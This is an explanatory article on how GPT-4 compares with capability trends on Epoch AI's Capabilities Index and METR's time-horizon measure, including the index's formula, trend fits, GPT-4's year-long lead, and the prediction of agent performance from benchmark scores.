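Since GPT-4's release, researchers have built two scales for comparing models from different years, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizons. GPT-4 was close to the trend on both. On the ECI, it was about five months ahead of the trend if the trend starts from PaLM and slightly behind if it starts from GPT-3.5. Its time horizon was two or three months ahead. GPT-4 led the ECI for almost a year, far longer than any later model, though slow progress by other developers explains much of that. Neither scale accounts for training compute, so these results only show how good GPT-4 was for its release date.

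### How the index combines benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years. GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU in 2020 and OpenAI's o3 scored 93% in 2025, which leaves later models almost no room to improve. Ho and colleagues got round this by joining benchmarks together. If some models have taken tests A and B, and others have taken B and C, the shared test links results on A to results on C. Epoch AI's index uses their formula:

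expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI has the steeper curve, so it separates models near its difficulty well but is less useful for models far above or below it.

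A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the observed scores, without information about release dates, developers or compute. The units are arbitrary, because stretching or shifting the whole scale would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the record in November 2026 was 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2.

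A single score hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to beat the formula's predictions on a coding benchmark and fall short on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. GPT-4 was also uneven. It led models of similar compute on MMLU but not on GPQA Diamond, and its place on the index is a compromise between such results.

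### GPT-4 against the index's trend

The standard index leaves out models released before 2023, so it has almost no earlier models to compare GPT-4 with. For a study of progress from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI added older models, including some with only three benchmark scores instead of the usual minimum of four.

| Model | Release date used | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
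| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3 to 122.2 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 114.6 | 98.9 to 118.8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118.3 to 131.0 |

Epoch AI then fitted a line with one bend to the scores of the 17 models that had set a record on release. The line fit best with the bend in April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then (90% interval 6 to 11) and by 15.5 afterwards.

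PaLM came out 0.94 years before GPT-4. Extending the earlier slope from its score gives

114.63 + 8.34 × 0.942 ≈ 122.5

GPT-4 scored 3.3 points more than that, which is about five months of progress. GPT-3.5, in Epoch AI's dating, came out almost exactly a year before GPT-4:

118.62 + 8.34 × 0.997 ≈ 126.9

With that starting point, GPT-4 was 1.1 points, or a month and a half, behind the trend. Both predictions fall well within GPT-4's 90% interval, so the index can't be used to tell whether GPT-4 was ahead of the trend or behind it.

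GPT-3.5 looks like the better starting point, because it held the record and PaLM never did. But the name covers several versions that OpenAI released during 2022. If the benchmark scores come from a version as late as the first ChatGPT, released at the end of November, the same slope gives only 121.0 for March 2023. GPT-4 would then be nearly five points, or seven months, ahead.

The slope also depends partly on GPT-4. Only six of the 17 record-setting models came before the bend, and GPT-4 is one of them. The four before it all came out within 14 weeks, between December 2021 and March 2022. A straight line through those four rises by 45 points a year and would put the record at about 163 by March 2023, well above GPT-5's score. Nobody can sensibly fit this trend using only models from before GPT-4, so it can't be used for a proper retrodiction. A line with a bend can also only represent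 a lasting change of pace, not a one-off jump.

In these data, the evidence for a jump is as strong for GPT-3.5 as for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 scored 8.7 points more than the previous record-holder, Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia had released less than seven weeks earlier. A year later, GPT-4 scored 7.2 points more than GPT-3.5. But Epoch AI warns against relying on the exact scores from before 2023, and the interval for Megatron-Turing NLG's score runs from 94 to 127.

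The result depends more on which version of GPT-4 is used than on whether the trend starts from PaLM or GPT-3.5. The June 2023 version scores 121.9, four points below the March one. Starting from PaLM, the trend predicts about 124.6 for June, so the June version is below the trend by nearly as much as the March version is above it. OpenAI may have made the model slightly worse at some tasks, but the gap could also come from the choice of tests. Epoch AI has results on GPQA Diamond and hard mathematics problems for the June version but couldn't get them for the March one.

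### What the 2026 revision could change

By September 2026, Epoch AI had more benchmark data. GPT-4's score had moved only from 125.8 to 126.2, but its interval had narrowed from 18 points wide to 9 (120.8 to 130.1). Both predictions for March 2023 are still inside the interval.

Epoch AI then replaced the statistical method, in a report that its *Our latest work* page lists under 4 November 2026. The old method found the single set of values that best fitted the scores, and estimated uncertainty by refitting to random samples of the data. The new method is Bayesian, so it estimates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

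The GPT-4 scores in this section predate that change. The revised method keeps the same curve and the same two fixed models. GPT-4 is only about four points below one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its central score has probably not moved far. PaLM is about 15 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its score may have moved more. The revision could therefore change the three-point gap between GPT-4 and the prediction from PaLM, even if GPT-4's score stays the same.

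### A year at the top

GPT-4 led the index from March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that no model since had led for nearly as long. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, at a little over three months. The typical leader since then has led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year ...*. The article calls GPT-4 "a genuine outlier at launch" but adds that competition has also become much fiercer.

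GPT-4 stayed at the top for a year. In the September 2026 data, the scores from that year fit the explanation that nobody else improved much at least as well as the explanation that GPT-4 started far ahead.

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| PaLM 2 (largest version) | Google | May 2023 | 114.7 |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July 2023 | 119.5 |
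| Claude Instant | Anthropic | August 2023 | 121.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | November 2023 | 126.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Google | December 2023 | 116.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 126.5 |

Claude 2 was barely better than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than a year earlier by Epoch AI's dating. So Anthropic was already far behind before GPT-4 came out, and an ordinary improvement would have kept OpenAI ahead for months. PaLM 2 used only about a third of GPT-4's estimated training compute. Google's larger Gemini Ultra might have come closer, but the data don't include a score for it.

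Epoch AI's September analysis fits a straight line to the ten record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. It excludes reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length before answering. The line rises by about 6 points a year. GPT-4 is 3.2 points above it and Claude 3 Opus is 2.7 points below. If both had been on the line, Opus would have beaten GPT-4 by about 6 points instead of 0.3. By this estimate, GPT-4's head start and the slow year that followed contributed about equally to its long lead.

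That split depends heavily on GPT-4, because it is the only model at the early end of the line and so has a large effect on the fit. Refitting the line to the other nine models gives a slope of nearly 11 points a year and a value of 116 for March 2023. GPT-4 would then be ten points, or eleven months, ahead of the trend, which is the strongest case for calling it an outlier.

But GPT-3.5 had probably passed 116 a year before GPT-4 came out, so the refitted line can't be right for 2022. The record rose by about 7 points in the year before GPT-4, by 0.3 in the year after, and by 11 in the year after that, even excluding reasoning models. The unusual part is the near-standstill after GPT-4, not the rise before it.

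The exact length of the lead is also uncertain. GPT-4 Turbo came within 0.2 points of GPT-4 in November 2023, and Opus later beat GPT-4 by 0.3, but each score could be off by several points. Slightly different benchmark results could have ended the lead after eight months or extended it to April 2024, when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6.

### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and has models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve of success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes 50%. A horizon of five minutes means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five minutes, however long the model takes.

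Epoch AI's copy of METR's results gives these values:

| Model | Time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 0 to 8 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 9 seconds | 4 to 15 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 14 to 59 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 2.5 to 9.7 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 2.9 to 12.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.5 hours |

From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the horizon grew about 36-fold, or by 5.16 doublings, in 33.5 months:

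33.5 ÷ 5.16 ≈ 6.5 months per doubling

In 2025, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, GPT-3's 9-second horizon would have grown to 4.1 minutes by March 2023. GPT-4's horizon was about 1.3 times as long, which the trend would have reached two or three months later. The predicted 4.1 minutes is well inside GPT-4's interval. METR fitted the trend to data that included both models, so some agreement was likely, but the trend also covers several years of later models.

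GPT-4 looks much more impressive when the projection starts from GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5's 36-second horizon represents March 2022, doubling every seven months gives 2 minutes a year later. GPT-4's horizon is 2.7 times that, and even the low end of its interval is higher. If GPT-3.5's horizon was at the top of its own interval, the prediction rises to 3.2 minutes, which is within GPT-4's interval.

So compared with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 looks behind schedule on one scale and well ahead on the other. This may be partly because of the models METR tested. For GPT-3.5, METR used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023, six months after GPT-4. Dating its result to March 2022 assumes that the first GPT-3.5 was equally good at these tasks. For GPT-3, METR used davinci-002, which OpenAI introduced in 2023 to replace the original. If the replacement was better, the real growth from GPT-3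 to GPT-4 was more than 36-fold.

The two scales are not independent evidence. When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A trend of 8.3 points a year is therefore equivalent to a doubling about every seven months, which is almost exactly METR's figure. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that the two charts are essentially the same chart with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither really measures capability.

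This objection matters for claims about how much GPT-4 improved. A 36-fold increase sounds enormous, but the rough equivalent of about 26 points on the index does not. The choice of axis doesn't affect which model led or for how long. Gaps in months are also safer than gaps in points, although they still depend on the shape of the fitted trend.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Epoch AI compared its improvement over GPT-4 with GPT-4's over GPT-3. Most tests on which GPT-3 could do anything useful were nearly solved by then, so Epoch AI chose different benchmarks for each step, favouring those that were widely cited at the time and hard for the earlier model. Both steps brought dramatic gains, which was partly inevitable because the earlier model's low scores left plenty of room for improvement. Epoch AI acknowledged that its comparison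 was subjective.

Time horizons, which allow a more direct comparison, increased 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch AI considered both increases consistent with the longer trend. The second increase took less time, about 29 months, so the horizon doubled every 6.2 months, slightly faster than the 6.5 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

The ECI gives a similar result. Epoch AI's extended data doesn't include GPT-3, so this comparison uses InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. InstructGPT scored 104.6, GPT-4 scored 21 points higher, and GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4. InstructGPT's score is probably higher than GPT-3's would be because of the extra training, and the uncertainty interval around it is more than 30 points wide. Neither measure suggests that the step to GPT-4 was exceptional among GPT generations.

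However, training compute grew about 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only three times as much as GPT-4. The plausible range for GPT-5 runs from roughly the same compute as GPT-4 to ten times as much. Yet the time horizon grew by a similar factor in both steps. A model can be exactly on METR's trend over time and still be far better or far worse than earlier models trained with the same compute.

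GPT-4's horizon appears to break the trend when compared directly with its compute, but GPT-2's result is too imprecise to use as one end of a trend line. GPT-3 used about 160 times as much compute as GPT-2, and its horizon was about four times as long. If that relationship had continued, GPT-4's horizon would have been 27 seconds, a twelfth of the measured figure. But the interval for GPT-2's horizon extends down to practically zero. If its true horizon was a quarter of a second, the same calculation gives GPT-4 about 3 minutes, which is within GPT-4's range.

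The compute needed to reach this horizon fell quickly after GPT-4. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, released 18 months later, had almost the same horizon, 5.2 minutes, with a bit more than a third of GPT-4's estimated compute. DeepSeek-V3 reached 18 minutes in December 2024 with about a sixth. As on GPQA Diamond, better methods soon made up for any advantage GPT-4 had.

### Predicting agent performance from simpler tests

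OpenAI's forecasts left out GPT-4's performance as an agent, a model that takes a series of steps towards a goal, such as looking something up in a database or buying a product on a website. One might expect surprises here, because a small improvement in each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing a long task.

Ruan and colleagues tested this with the few measures of ability that they had built from models' scores on ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval. They related these measures to performance on agent tasks. In simplified form, the equation is

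log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b

where p is a model's score on the agent tasks, S₁ to S₃ are its summary scores on the ordinary benchmarks, and the weights w and the constant b come from the fit. The left side turns a score between 0 and 1 into a number without limits, which makes an S-shaped relationship into a straight line.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the equation to weaker models and held back GPT-4's agent results. Given GPT-4's ordinary benchmark scores, the equation accurately predicted its agent results on two collections of tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. GPT-4's much better performance as an agent was therefore roughly in line with its other scores. The evidence is limited because few models had agent results, and GPT-4's were already public when the researchers designed the test.

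This differs from predicting GPT-4's performance from its compute. The method needs GPT-4's own benchmark scores, so nobody could have used it before OpenAI trained and tested the model. It would also have worked if GPT-4 had been far above the compute trend. If a developer found a way to get twice the usual ability from the same compute, and its model did much better than expected on MMLU and HumanEval, the equation would correctly predict strong agent performance from those high scores. It would not show that the model had broken a trend. A forecast from compute would be too low for every test.

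Ho and colleagues did something similar with time horizons. They converted their capability scores, on the original version of the scale, into minutes:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-4's capability on that scale is 1.60, so the formula gives a time horizon of 3.8 minutes. METR measured 5.4 minutes, so GPT-4 did somewhat better on METR's tasks than expected from its benchmark scores, but the prediction is well within the measurement's error. The formula accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon among the models that Ho and colleagues compared. They fitted it to a random 60% of those models, possibly including GPT-4.
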